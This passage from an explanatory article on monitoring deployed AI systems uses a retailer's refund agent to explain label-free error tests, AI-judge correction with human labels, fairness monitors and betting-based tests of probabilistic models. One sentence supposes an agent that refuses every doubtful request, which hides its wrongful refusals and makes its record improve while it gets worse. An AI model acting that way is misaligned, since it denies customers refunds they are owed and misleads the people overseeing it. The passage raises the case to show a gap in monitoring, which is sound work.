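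A rough estimate can still help with decisions about costs. For the polyp model, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues give an illustrative example that draws on American cost figures. They assigned $635 to a correct detection, $6,735 to a missed polyp and about $1,925 to an examination by a clinician. The model working alone became more expensive than always using a clinician once about 40% of the images were unfamiliar. When the detector passed the images it flagged to a clinician, this threshold rose to about 90%.

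A simple flag also can't distinguish a slightly blurred image from a useless one. *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the best threshold for one kind of shift did not necessarily suit another, so it used the detectors' measurements to predict the size of the model's loss. The predictor, trained on artificially altered images, had an average error of 5% on real shifts in a polyp benchmark.

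### Sequential tests without labels

Amoukou and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, designed a test for a rise in errors that needs no labels after deployment. It works in three steps:

1. On labelled past cases, train a second model, the *error estimator*, to predict from the input how large the main model's error will be.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off above which the estimator flags a case, and measure how often it flags one where the main model's error was in fact small.
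3. In use, track the share of flagged cases, subtract the share of false flags from step 2, and raise an alarm when the result is clearly higher than it was on the labelled cases.

Suppose the retailer's estimator flagged 3% of the decisions in the second step. The agent was wrong in two-thirds of these, so true flags made up 2% of all decisions and false flags 1%. A few months later, the estimator flags 8% of decisions. If false flags still make up at most 1% of all decisions, the agent is wrong in at least 7%. To allow for chance, monitors use lower bounds that hold at every moment, as with labelled data.

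The guarantee against false alarms depends on that "if". On average since deployment, false flags must be no more common than before:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{flag, small error}) \;\le\; P_0(\text{flag, small error}),$$

where $P_0$ refers to the labelled cases and $P_k$ to case $k$ in use. Furniture questions could break this assumption. If they look difficult to the estimator but the agent answers them well, false flags might rise to 6% while true flags stay at 2%, and the alarm would be false. The assumption also offers no protection against missed violations. After a change to the return period, an estimator that learned from the old cases will produce the same scores as before, however many decisions are now wrong.

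The estimators in the experiments predicted the size of an error poorly, generally explaining less than 30% of its variation. Ranking cases from low to high error is easier, so the test counts flags instead of averaging the predicted errors. The researchers judged each method against the same test with access to the true errors. Counting flags detected 83% of the harmful generated shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predictions detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

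They also trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Counting flags detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false, while averaging detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. Because counting flags still missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is still performing well.

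### Models that adapt in use

Some models change during deployment. In *test-time adaptation*, software adjusts the model's weights to new inputs without labels, for instance to make its predictions more confident. This can help the model cope with a shift, but it can also make the model collapse, giving the same answer to every input.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) adapted the label-free test to such models in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*. They replaced the error estimator with the model's own uncertainty, defined as one minus its highest class probability. Because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, they reset the cut-off for each updated version by running it on 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment. Their assumption is weaker than the one above because it allows false flags to increase as long as enough unflagged errors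 offset them.

The experiments tested several adaptation methods, with the limit set at a rise of five percentage points in the error rate. When severe noise was added to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It raised no alarm on unaltered photographs or on satellite images where the error rate rose slowly but stayed within the limit. In a deliberately induced collapse, it raised an alarm shortly after the model began to give the same answer for every input.

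The monitor worked poorly with methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because these made the uncertainty too similar across inputs. It worked better when it measured how close an input was to the typical example of a class. The assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test for a model without adaptation. A retailer can't easily tell whether the assumption holds, because checking it requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without.

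### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Even a few labels make these assumptions unnecessary. The retailer's staff can re-examine 100 refund decisions a day, while a language model acting as a judge can assess all of them. The judge makes mistakes, but the cases that staff have also checked show how large its bias is. Suppose one day's results are:

| | Judge finds wrong | Staff find wrong |
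|---|---|---|
| 1,500 decisions that only the judge assessed | 8% | – |
| 100 decisions that both assessed | 7% | 10% |

The judge's figure was three percentage points too low on the shared cases. Adding those three points to its figure for the other decisions gives an estimate of 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%.

This is the basic step in *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed to supplement scarce labels. With $N$ decisions that only the judge assessed and $n$ that staff also checked, the estimate is

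$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\ell_i,$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if staff find the decision wrong, $\tilde\ell$ is 1 if the judge does, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. With $\eta = 1$ it is 11%. With $\eta = 0$ it ignores the judge and is 10%.

The sum can also be written as 10% + (8% − 7%). The judge found a lower error rate among the shared cases than among the rest. This suggests that the random sample contained slightly too few wrong decisions, so the staff's figure needs a small upward adjustment. The adjustment is zero on average because both sets of decisions come from the same stream. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any judge, even a useless one, as long as the retailer sets $\eta$ before it sees the day's data.

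A good judge makes the estimate more precise. With 100 staff labels alone, the standard error of the 10% figure is 3 percentage points. Suppose the judge caught six of the ten errors that staff found and wrongly objected to one correct decision. The combined estimate then has a standard error of about 2.3 points, as if staff had labelled about 167 decisions. The best setting is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, \tilde\ell)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\ell)},$$

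which is about 0.76 here and increases the equivalent to about 180 labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from recent past data. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the staff's, the formula gives zero and the estimate uses only the staff's labels.

The alarm compares the same two risk bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, and the limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about the judge's quality. However, relying on the judge widens the range of the estimate from a single step. With $\eta = 1$, the range is −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the bounds have to allow for this. The alarm comes sooner only if the judge reduces the variance enough to offset the wider range.

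### The language-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model answering questions from medical, scientific and common-sense benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. The average risk passed its limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target in separate runs without a harmful change.

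The gain depended on the judge. The table gives the average step at which the alarm was raised for each of five judges, with $\eta$ either fixed at 1 or adjusted from past data.

| Judge | Alarm with $\eta = 1$ | Alarm with adjusted $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed setting, the weakest judge saved almost nothing. GPT-4.1 shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170. By then it had assessed around 7,200 answers and saved about 80 true labels, which is worthwhile if each label takes an expert half an hour rather than a few seconds. All five judges are now old, and a current model would probably save more.

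In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which used no labels, raised none during the test. When the prediction-powered monitor used the classifier's confidence in each answer instead of a second model's labels, it again raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

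In these experiments the true labels were known answers to test questions. For R3 they would be staff decisions, which the guarantee assumes are correct. If staff and the agent misread the refund policy in the same way, the monitor will not raise an alarm. If the judge shares the agent's misreading but staff read the policy correctly, there is less harm because the staff labels reveal the judge's bias.

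The retailer also has to choose the shared cases at random. If staff check only decisions that customers complained about, the three-point correction reflects the judge's bias on those decisions, which may be quite different from its bias on the rest.

### Labels that arrive late

Staff can re-examine a refund within a day, but some errors show up only later, such as when a customer disputes a charge. If these labels take 60 days to arrive, the retailer can match each one to the date of the decision and run the monitor 60 days behind. This keeps the guarantee but delays any alarm by two months.

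Alternatively, it can combine the judge's current figure with the correction from two months ago. This gives an immediate estimate, but it is reliable only if the judge's bias has not changed. If the retailer shortens its return period and both the agent and the judge still use the old policy, the judge will approve the new errors and the old correction will be far too small. A sensible compromise is to investigate when the early estimate is poor, but to base the formal alarm on complete labels.

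Labels also arrive at different times, and errors often come to light at different speeds. Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and customers report half of them within a month. A monitor that counts every unreported decision as correct will calculate an error rate of 3% after a month, when the true rate is 6%. The retailer can avoid this by comparing decisions of the same age. If customers reported 1.5% of decisions as wrong within 30 days during the acceptance period and now report 3%, errors have probably doubled. The comparison fails if reporting changes, for example when a new button in the app makes it easier to complain.

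### Labels that exist only for approved cases

Waiting for labels doesn't help if the model's decision determines whether a label will ever exist. Suppose the model approves 800 of 1,000 refund requests and refuses 200. When the goods come back, the warehouse finds that 16 of the approved refunds were not due. The observed error rate is 2%, but the warehouse never receives the goods from the refused requests, so it can't check those decisions. The overall error rate could be from 1.6%, if every refusal was right, to 21.6%, if every refusal was wrong. Data from more approved requests won't narrow this range much.

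Such a record can improve while the agent gets worse. An agent that starts refusing every doubtful request will make fewer wrong approvals, and its wrongful refusals won't appear in the data. An AI judge can assess the refusals too, but if all the human labels come from approvals, the correction for the judge's bias is based only on approvals. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution.

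The retailer can solve the problem by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals. Suppose they check 50 approvals and find one error, and check 50 refusals and find ten. The combined sample has an error rate of 11%, but it contains far too many refusals. Weighting each group by its share of all requests gives

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\%,$$

which is above R3's limit, although the rate among approvals is only 2%.

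When a bank refuses a loan, staff can check whether the refusal followed the bank's rules, but they can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, and accept the losses.

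## Monitoring fairness between groups

R4 allows the approval rates of two customer groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points. Suppose the agent has approved 248 of 400 requests from group a (62%) and 220 of 400 from group b (55%). If R4 is a rule about these 800 decisions, a program can establish by counting that the desk has broken it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, call this reading outcome fairness and point out that it needs no assumptions about how the decisions came about. But the retailer mainly wants to know whether the agent tends to favour one group, because such a tendency will also affect next month's customers. On that reading, R4 limits the difference between two probabilities, which the 800 decisions can only estimate.

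Temporal-logic monitors are usually finite automata, which cannot keep the growing counts needed to calculate an approval rate or the error rate in R3. They also cannot express how uncertain an estimate is. Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria replaced the automaton with a *register monitor*, which stores numbers and can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare them. After each decision, the monitor returns an estimate and an interval around it.

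### Fairness rules as arithmetic

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build specifications from terms of the form $\rho(r \mid q)$, the probability that event $r$ comes directly after event $q$. The quantity in R4 is

$$\rho(\text{approve} \mid a) - \rho(\text{approve} \mid b).$$

Dividing the two terms instead of subtracting them gives *disparate impact*, a ratio that should be close to 1. A more general version of the language can also express properties of averages, such as the difference between two groups' expected salaries.

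The monitor for R4 returns "violated" if the whole interval lies above 5 points or below −5, and "satisfied" if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

The basic method assumes that the log comes from a Markov chain whose states the monitor can observe. For the retailer, this means that every request from group a has the same probability of approval, regardless of earlier decisions. The monitor pairs the first decision for group a with the first for group b, the second with the second, and so on. If the decisions are yes, no, yes for group a and no, yes, yes for group b, the differences are 1, −1 and 0. Their average, 0, estimates the gap between the groups' approval probabilities. The more common group always has unpaired decisions, so the monitor stores only the number of yes and no decisions and draws from these in random order to form new pairs.

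When a rule multiplies the probabilities of approval and refusal for the same group, the monitor takes the two outcomes from different requests. If it used a single request, the product would always be zero, because a request can't be both approved and refused.

### How many cases R4 needs

The simplest interval for the gap comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group separately at 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. With 400 cases per group, each approval rate has a margin of 7.4 points. The resulting interval runs from about −8 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with both a serious violation and no difference.

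If the true gap is 7 points, the margin has to shrink to 2 points before the monitor can show that the gap exceeds 5. The number of cases depends heavily on the method:

| Method, at 95% confidence | Gap with 400 cases per group | Cases per group for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each group separately | −7.8 to 21.8 | 22,000 |
| Hoeffding on pairs, as in Henzinger and colleagues | −6.6 to 20.6 | 18,400 |
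| Hoeffding on the difference between the two averages | −2.6 to 16.6 | 9,200 |
| Normal approximation | 0.2 to 13.8 | 4,600 |

The third method needs half as many cases as the second because it uses the independence of the two groups' decisions. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues mention the same improvement for another monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023). The normal approximation has no exact guarantee, but it is accurate for samples of this size. Bounds that use the variance wouldn't help much here, since decisions with approval rates near 50% have nearly the maximum variance. They would help far more if the agent approved nearly every request.

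Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic. If the true gap is 7 points, the observed gap falls below 7 about half the time, and the interval then still includes 5. An 80% chance of showing the violation requires about 9,500 cases per group, based on the normal approximation.

All four methods are designed for a single check. For monitors that staff read every day, Henzinger and colleagues also give an anytime-valid interval. With 400 pairs, its margin is 29.5 points instead of 13.6, and it needs about 99,000 pairs to reduce the margin to 2 points. A betting monitor, like the one for R3, could use the same pairs and is clearly the better choice for R4. It would need about 8,900 pairs on average if its stake happened to suit a gap of 7 points, and somewhat more if it had to learn the stake.

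### Lending and admissions experiments

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated decisions by a bank and a college. For the bank, they monitored the gap in loan approvals between groups, and separately the same gap among applicants who would repay. For the college, they monitored the *social burden*, the average amount that qualified students spend, for instance on private tuition, to reach the admission cutoff.

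| Property | Average time per update | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in loan approvals | 13.0 microseconds | 15 |
| Gap among applicants who would repay | 21.6 microseconds | 29 |
| Social burden of admissions | 53.8 microseconds | 46 |

These times were measured on a 2017 laptop, so computing time is no obstacle at a refund desk. The intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true values. But the simulated bank and college were Markov chains, as the method assumes, so the experiments don't show how well it works on real applicants.

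An outside auditor often cannot observe the system's full state. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) consider a monitor that has access to each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not, for example, the credit score. Hidden factors can make successive decisions depend on each other. Cano and colleagues illustrate the problem with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If someone tosses the same coin many times before switching, a monitor that assumes independent tosses will report a bias with high confidence, even though heads and tails balance out in the long run.

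The remedy is to assume an upper limit on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the process's starting state stops mattering. The margin grows with the square root of this limit, so the method is useful only to someone who can justify a short mixing time. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, a cautious calculation put the limit at about 170,000 steps, and after 700 million observations the interval still covered every possible value. Reducing the margin on the approval gap to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or more than 2,000 years at a million applications a day. In a toy example of a random walk on the corners of a cube, lowering the limit from 205 steps to 7.45 made the intervals about five times narrower.

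### When the system or the population changes

Decisions can also change the people they affect. In the model that Henzinger and colleagues used in 2023, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by one point and a default lowers it by one. In a group of $N$ people, the average score therefore moves by $1/N$. If $D_s$ is the total change in the average before case $s$, and $x_s$ the score observed in that case, the estimate of the current average is

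$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(x_s - D_s) + D_t.$$

The monitor subtracts the known changes to estimate the average at the start, then adds them back. It does this for each group and reports the difference between them, and each update takes about 3 microseconds. In the simulation, a lending policy designed to give both groups equal opportunity led to a less fair distribution of credit scores in the long run than a policy that only maximised the bank's reward. Monitoring only the approval decisions would not have detected this.

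The method requires a known rule for how each event changes the average. The retailer has no such rule, because nobody knows how a refusal today affects a customer's next request. The retailer can count past decisions without assuming anything about the process, but it needs assumptions to judge future ones. Cano and colleagues show that if the process may change in any way at any time, no past record determines the long-run average.

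The retailer can at least restart the estimate after each update of the agent and use a window of recent cases. Without a window, a long record with no gap would hide a new gap, just as a long good history delays the alarm for R3. But short windows contain few cases. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring service that raises an alert when one window's confidence interval falls outside the allowed range. The paper's own monitor adds up small excesses across windows. A weekly excess of 2 points may never stand out in a single window, but it adds up to 20 points in ten weeks.

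### RTLola and FairMon

A real log mixes events from many cases, so a monitor first has to separate them. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) use a specification that groups related events into separate trials and estimates probabilities across them. They write it in RTLola, a specification language for data streams. Input streams carry the incoming data, output streams compute new values from them, and a *trigger* raises an alarm when a condition becomes true.

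Their real-world example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Each statistical trial begins with a risk score and runs for two years, because the monitor can't count someone as not having reoffended until then. For the retailer, a trial would be one refund request and the decision on it. If a customer sends 30 requests after one failed delivery, counting them as 30 independent trials makes the interval too narrow.

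The specifications were long and easy to get wrong, which led to a dedicated tool in September 2026. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, added probability operators to RTLola, along with live plots. With `a` true for customers in group a, R4 takes one line:

`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: a) - approved.prob(given: ¬a)) > 0.05`

The operators cut the COMPAS specification from 30 lines to 13. Another option limits the calculation to a recent period.

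Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025, using a public database of moderation decisions that EU law requires. More than 90% of decisions on Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. This pattern suggests that the share depends on when German-speaking moderators work. The data don't show whether the automated decisions were worse.

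The triggers in these examples compare estimates without an interval. If both groups had a true approval rate of 58%, the one-line version of R4 would have about a 15% chance of raising an alarm at a single check with 400 cases per group. To reduce early false alarms, FairMon can pull estimates towards an expected value, for example by starting as if it had already seen 100 requests with 60 approvals. This also hides real differences in small groups. If the agent then approves only 15 of 50 requests from a group, the estimate is 50% instead of 30%.

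### Small groups and missing group data

Suppose group b makes up 5% of the retailer's 1,000 daily requests. Pairing then yields only 50 pairs a day, so collecting the 18,400 pairs needed for a 2-point margin takes a year. Comparing the two averages directly takes 97 days because it uses all the decisions for the larger group. Even if the retailer knew the larger group's approval rate exactly, it would still need about 4,600 cases from the smaller group. After 1,000 cases from the smaller group, the margin is 4.4 points, so the monitor can confirm a violation only if the observed gap is above 9.4 points.

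FairMon's COMPAS specification compares the highest group rate with the lowest, and the difference expected by chance grows with the number of groups. With ten groups of 400 cases each and the same true approval rate of 58%, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by 7.6 percentage points. A retailer with many small groups needs to allow a larger difference, measure over a longer period, or have staff review individual refusals.

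All these monitors need each customer's group, which many companies don't record. Suppose the retailer has the 800 decisions from the start of this section and 200 more, including 117 approvals, for customers whose group is unknown. Depending on which groups those customers belong to, the gap across all 1,000 decisions could be anywhere from −14 to 25 points. Collecting more data won't remove this uncertainty if the share of unknown customers stays the same.

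Guessing customers' groups, for instance from their names, introduces a different error. If the groups are equally large and the guesses are right 80% of the time, whatever the decision, a true gap of 7 points is measured as 4.2 and appears to comply with R4. The retailer can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but it must first measure how accurate the guesses are, and it needs almost three times as many cases for the same precision. Asking a sample of customers to state their group is more reliable, provided those who answer resemble those who don't.

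### Choosing between definitions of fairness

R4 requires *demographic parity*, meaning similar approval rates in both groups. That may be the wrong requirement if the groups ask for different things. Suppose the agent approves 70% of requests about clothing and 40% of requests about electronics, whichever group the customer belongs to. If clothing makes up 73% of group a's requests and 50% of group b's, their overall approval rates are 62% and 55%. *Conditional statistical parity* requires similar approval rates only among customers with similar requests, so the agent satisfies it. But somebody has to decide in advance which factors may legitimately affect approval. If there is no good reason to treat electronics requests more strictly, conditioning on the product hides the unfairness.

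*Equalised odds* requires equal error rates instead. Let $d$ be the share of a group's requests where a refund is due, $t$ the probability that the agent approves a due refund and $f$ the probability that it approves one that is not due. The approval rate is $dt + (1-d)f$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is

$$(t - f)(d_a - d_b).$$

Both definitions can hold exactly only if the groups have equal shares of due refunds, or if the agent approves due and undue refunds equally often. Suppose refunds are due in 65% of group a's requests and 55% of group b's. An agent that makes no mistakes then has a gap of 10 points and violates R4. An agent with equal error rates for both groups could meet R4 only if $t - f$ were at most 0.5, so it would have to make many mistakes.

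The choice of fairness measure matters even more when software acts on the result, as do the tools described in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), which intervene in decisions during deployment. For a refund desk, where a policy determines what each customer is owed, equal error rates (equalised odds) seem the fairer aim. But a monitor can check R4 as soon as the agent decides, while checking equalised odds also requires knowing which refunds were due. For refused requests, the retailer learns this only if staff re-examine a random sample from each group.

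## Checking the assumptions behind a formal guarantee

The retailer's planners base their backlog forecast on R5, which requires staff to resolve an escalated case on the same day with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. They assume that on each day a case is open, staff resolve it by the evening with a probability in that range. At the lower end, the chance that a case is still open after three days is

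$$0.35^3 \approx 4.3\%,$$

so the planners can promise that staff will resolve at least 95% of cases within three days.

Formal guarantees for systems that involve chance usually state that a property holds with at least a given probability if the environment behaves as modelled. The proof doesn't show that the environment does behave that way. If staff actually resolve only 55% of open cases a day, 9.1% of cases are still open after three days, and the promise fails even though the calculation was correct. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) treat a verified guarantee as void once the system leaves the conditions the guarantee assumes, so they monitor those assumptions.

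The retailer could check the three-day promise by counting late cases. But no finite trace can show whether a promise such as "staff eventually resolve every case" is kept. In the planners' model this promise holds with probability 1, because $0.35^n$ approaches zero as the number of days $n$ grows. A monitor can still test the daily probability on which that result depends. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the same reason for monitoring the conditions of a proof when the property has no deadline.

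### Markov models with ranges

The planners' forecast is a Markov chain. In a *Markov decision process*, someone also picks an action in each state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state. For example, a manager might leave a case with the general team or pass it to a specialist. The *interval* version gives each probability a range instead of an exact value.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of such models, describe the calculation as a game. The manager picks the action, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" then picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. If $V_n(s)$ is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from state $s$ within $n$ steps, then

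$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_n(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ contains the distributions that the model allows after action $a$. Suppose the general team resolves a case with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and the specialist with one between 0.60 and 0.95. The specialist has the higher midpoint, but the general team has the better worst case, so the plan with the strongest one-day guarantee uses the general team.

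Nature may choose a different value each time. R5 therefore allows a rate of 65% on Mondays and 85% on Fridays.

### Betting against the whole range

In October 2026, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, set out a general framework for testing such models in use. As with R3, the monitor starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The difference is that each bet has to be fair under every distribution in the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the set of next-step distributions that the model allows. If outcome $x$ multiplies the wealth by $e(x)$, the condition is

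$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[e(x)] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The framework's running example is a simulated agent walking along a line in the wind, whose intended step should succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Since R5 has the same range, the retailer can use the same bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. It is enough to check the two ends of the range:

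$$0.65 \times 1.1 + 0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.855, \qquad 0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995.$$

Neither exceeds 1, so the bet is fair. If staff actually resolve 95% of cases on the same day, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045$$

per case, and the wealth reaches $20 after about 67 cases. The best bet for a rate of 95% uses factors of about 1.118 and 0.333 and takes about 59. Factors of 1.17 and 0 are also fair and have a higher expected payoff, but the first unresolved case would wipe out all the wealth.

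This alarm means that staff are resolving more cases than the model allows, which makes the three-day promise safer than before. The test checks whether the model is accurate, and an inaccurate model doesn't necessarily mean harm. Someone still has to find out why the rate rose.

The same bet can't detect a fall in the rate, because at 55% it loses about 30% of its wealth per case. The retailer needs an opposite bet, for instance with factors of 0.85 after a success and 1.27 after a failure, which reaches $20 after about 165 cases at that rate. It can run both bets with 50 cents each, which delays the alarm for a rise to about 82 cases and the alarm for a fall to about 203. The retailer can tell whether the rate rose or fell by checking which bet made the money.

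If the retailer cares only about the three-day promise, it can drop the first bet, because the proof uses only the lower limit of 65%. Giacobbe and colleagues build one-sided monitors of this kind. Their proofs rely on a *certificate*, a number assigned to each state that must change on average in a required way, such as falling by a set amount per step. In their example of a robot climbing a hill, the number is the distance to the target. The monitor bets only that the distance falls too slowly, so its wealth does not grow systematically when the robot climbs faster than expected.

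### Four design choices

The retailer doesn't know the true rate, so the monitor has to learn how to bet. Kurečka and colleagues divide the design into four choices:

- The *features* are what the monitor knows about the past and about each possible outcome, such as the type of case or the weekday.
- The *parameterisation* is the formula that turns features into weights, which express how strongly to bet on each outcome.
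- The *bet construction* turns any weights into a fair bet.
- The *learning component* adjusts the formula's parameters as outcomes arrive.

The limit on false alarms depends only on how the bets are constructed. An engineer could use a neural network to produce the weights, and a bad network would delay the alarm without causing extra false ones.

The simpler construction treats the weights as payoffs and divides them by their highest expected value under the model. The other treats the weights as a guess $q$ at the true distribution, finds the closest distribution $p^*$ that the model allows, and bets $q(x)/p^*(x)$. For a guess of 95%, the closest allowed value is 85%, which gives the best bet above. A guess of 75% is already in the range, so both factors are 1 and the monitor risks nothing.

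For some kinds of hypothesis, another valid method can find a mismatch that no betting monitor can detect. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every uncertainty set is a *polytope*, the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. In that case, for any monitor with a valid limit on false alarms, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its alarm no later on any possible history. Interval models meet this condition, so the retailer loses nothing by using only bets, although the theorem doesn't identify the right bet.

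Their own design, a *mixture of linear monitors*, gives outcome $x$ the weight

$$w_x = \exp(\varphi_x \cdot \theta),$$

where $\varphi_x$ lists the outcome's features and $\theta$ the parameters. The program draws 300 values of $\theta$ at random, runs a bettor with each and averages their wealth. Bettors with useful parameters soon hold most of the money. For a mixture over all values of $\theta$, the researchers prove that the logarithm of the wealth falls behind that of the best single bettor by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. The 300 draws approximate this mixture, so they keep the limit on false alarms but not necessarily the guarantee on speed.

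### Detection times

The walking agent example shows how much the features matter. The agent chooses to go left 90% of the time, but a wind that the model leaves out always pushes it to the right.

| Monitor | What it learns from | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor | Already knows the true probabilities | 130 |
| Mixture of linear monitors | Predicted probabilities and position on the line | 350 |
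| Score-based monitor | How probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise monitor | Separate counts for each position and action | 2,100 |

The transition-wise monitor, which follows earlier tests for Markov chains, has to learn the effect of the same wind separately at every position. The score-based monitor adapts a method from *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) that scores a model's predictions against what happened. It learns quickly, but it can't distinguish left from right. The wind makes slips rarer in one direction and more common in the other, so if the agent chooses both directions equally often, the average slip rate remains exactly as predicted and the score-based monitor can't detect the wind.

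R5 has the same weakness. Suppose half the escalated cases concern billing and staff resolve 95% of them on the same day, while the other half concern the warehouse and staff resolve 55%. The overall rate is 75%, in the middle of the range, although both groups are outside it. If these rates stay the same on later days, 9.1% of warehouse cases and 4.6% of all cases are still open after three days, and the overall figure exceeds the calculated limit of 4.3%. A monitor that uses the type of case as a feature could detect the mismatch after about 83 cases with the best bets.

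The main experiments covered 925 monitoring cases over 23 environments. Eighteen of the environments were Markov chains from a standard collection, including models of communication protocols, and five were grids or lines with wind. The researchers distorted the models of the chains in nine ways and left the wind out of the models of the grids and lines. They ran each case 300 times, with 10,000 steps per run. When the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case.

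The researchers compared detection on the 210,221 runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these, the score-based monitor 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. The mixture was faster than the score-based monitor on 35.3% of runs and slower on 11.6%, and most of the others were ties. On the grids and lines, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the mixture detected the wind. Coordinates suit a wind that always blows in one direction, and the researchers knew about the wind, whereas a retailer has to guess which features will reveal a future problem.

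### Whether organisations have models worth monitoring

Organisations often have the records to build a simple model of queues and staff. Suilen and colleagues explain that the ranges for the model's probabilities can come from confidence intervals. For example, if staff resolved three-quarters of 185 past cases on the same day, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.85 for the probability of same-day resolution. The model checkers PRISM and Storm both support basic interval models.

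More data make the range narrower, which can make the monitor too sensitive. With 18,500 past cases, the range would be 0.74 to 0.76, and ordinary differences between Mondays and Fridays could trigger an alarm. Similarly, Kurečka and colleagues consider it uninformative to monitor a single learned set of exact probabilities, because the set is almost certainly slightly wrong. The retailer can instead derive the limit from its promise. Resolving 95% of cases within three days requires a daily rate of at least 63.2%, so the monitor needs to test whether the rate falls below that.

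The AI agent itself is harder to model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, reduce an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. They then learn a Markov chain by counting how often one situation follows another. In driving tests, their monitor warned of every traffic violation or collision, in one scenario nearly 16 seconds ahead with a threshold that caused no false alarms. But they learned each driving model from only 30 recorded runs, deliberately far fewer than a formal guarantee requires, because small errors in the probabilities could grow by a factor of ten million or more. The probabilities can therefore give useful warnings, but they don't support a guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also didn't update the models during use, so a new version of the retailer's agent could make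 such a model obsolete.

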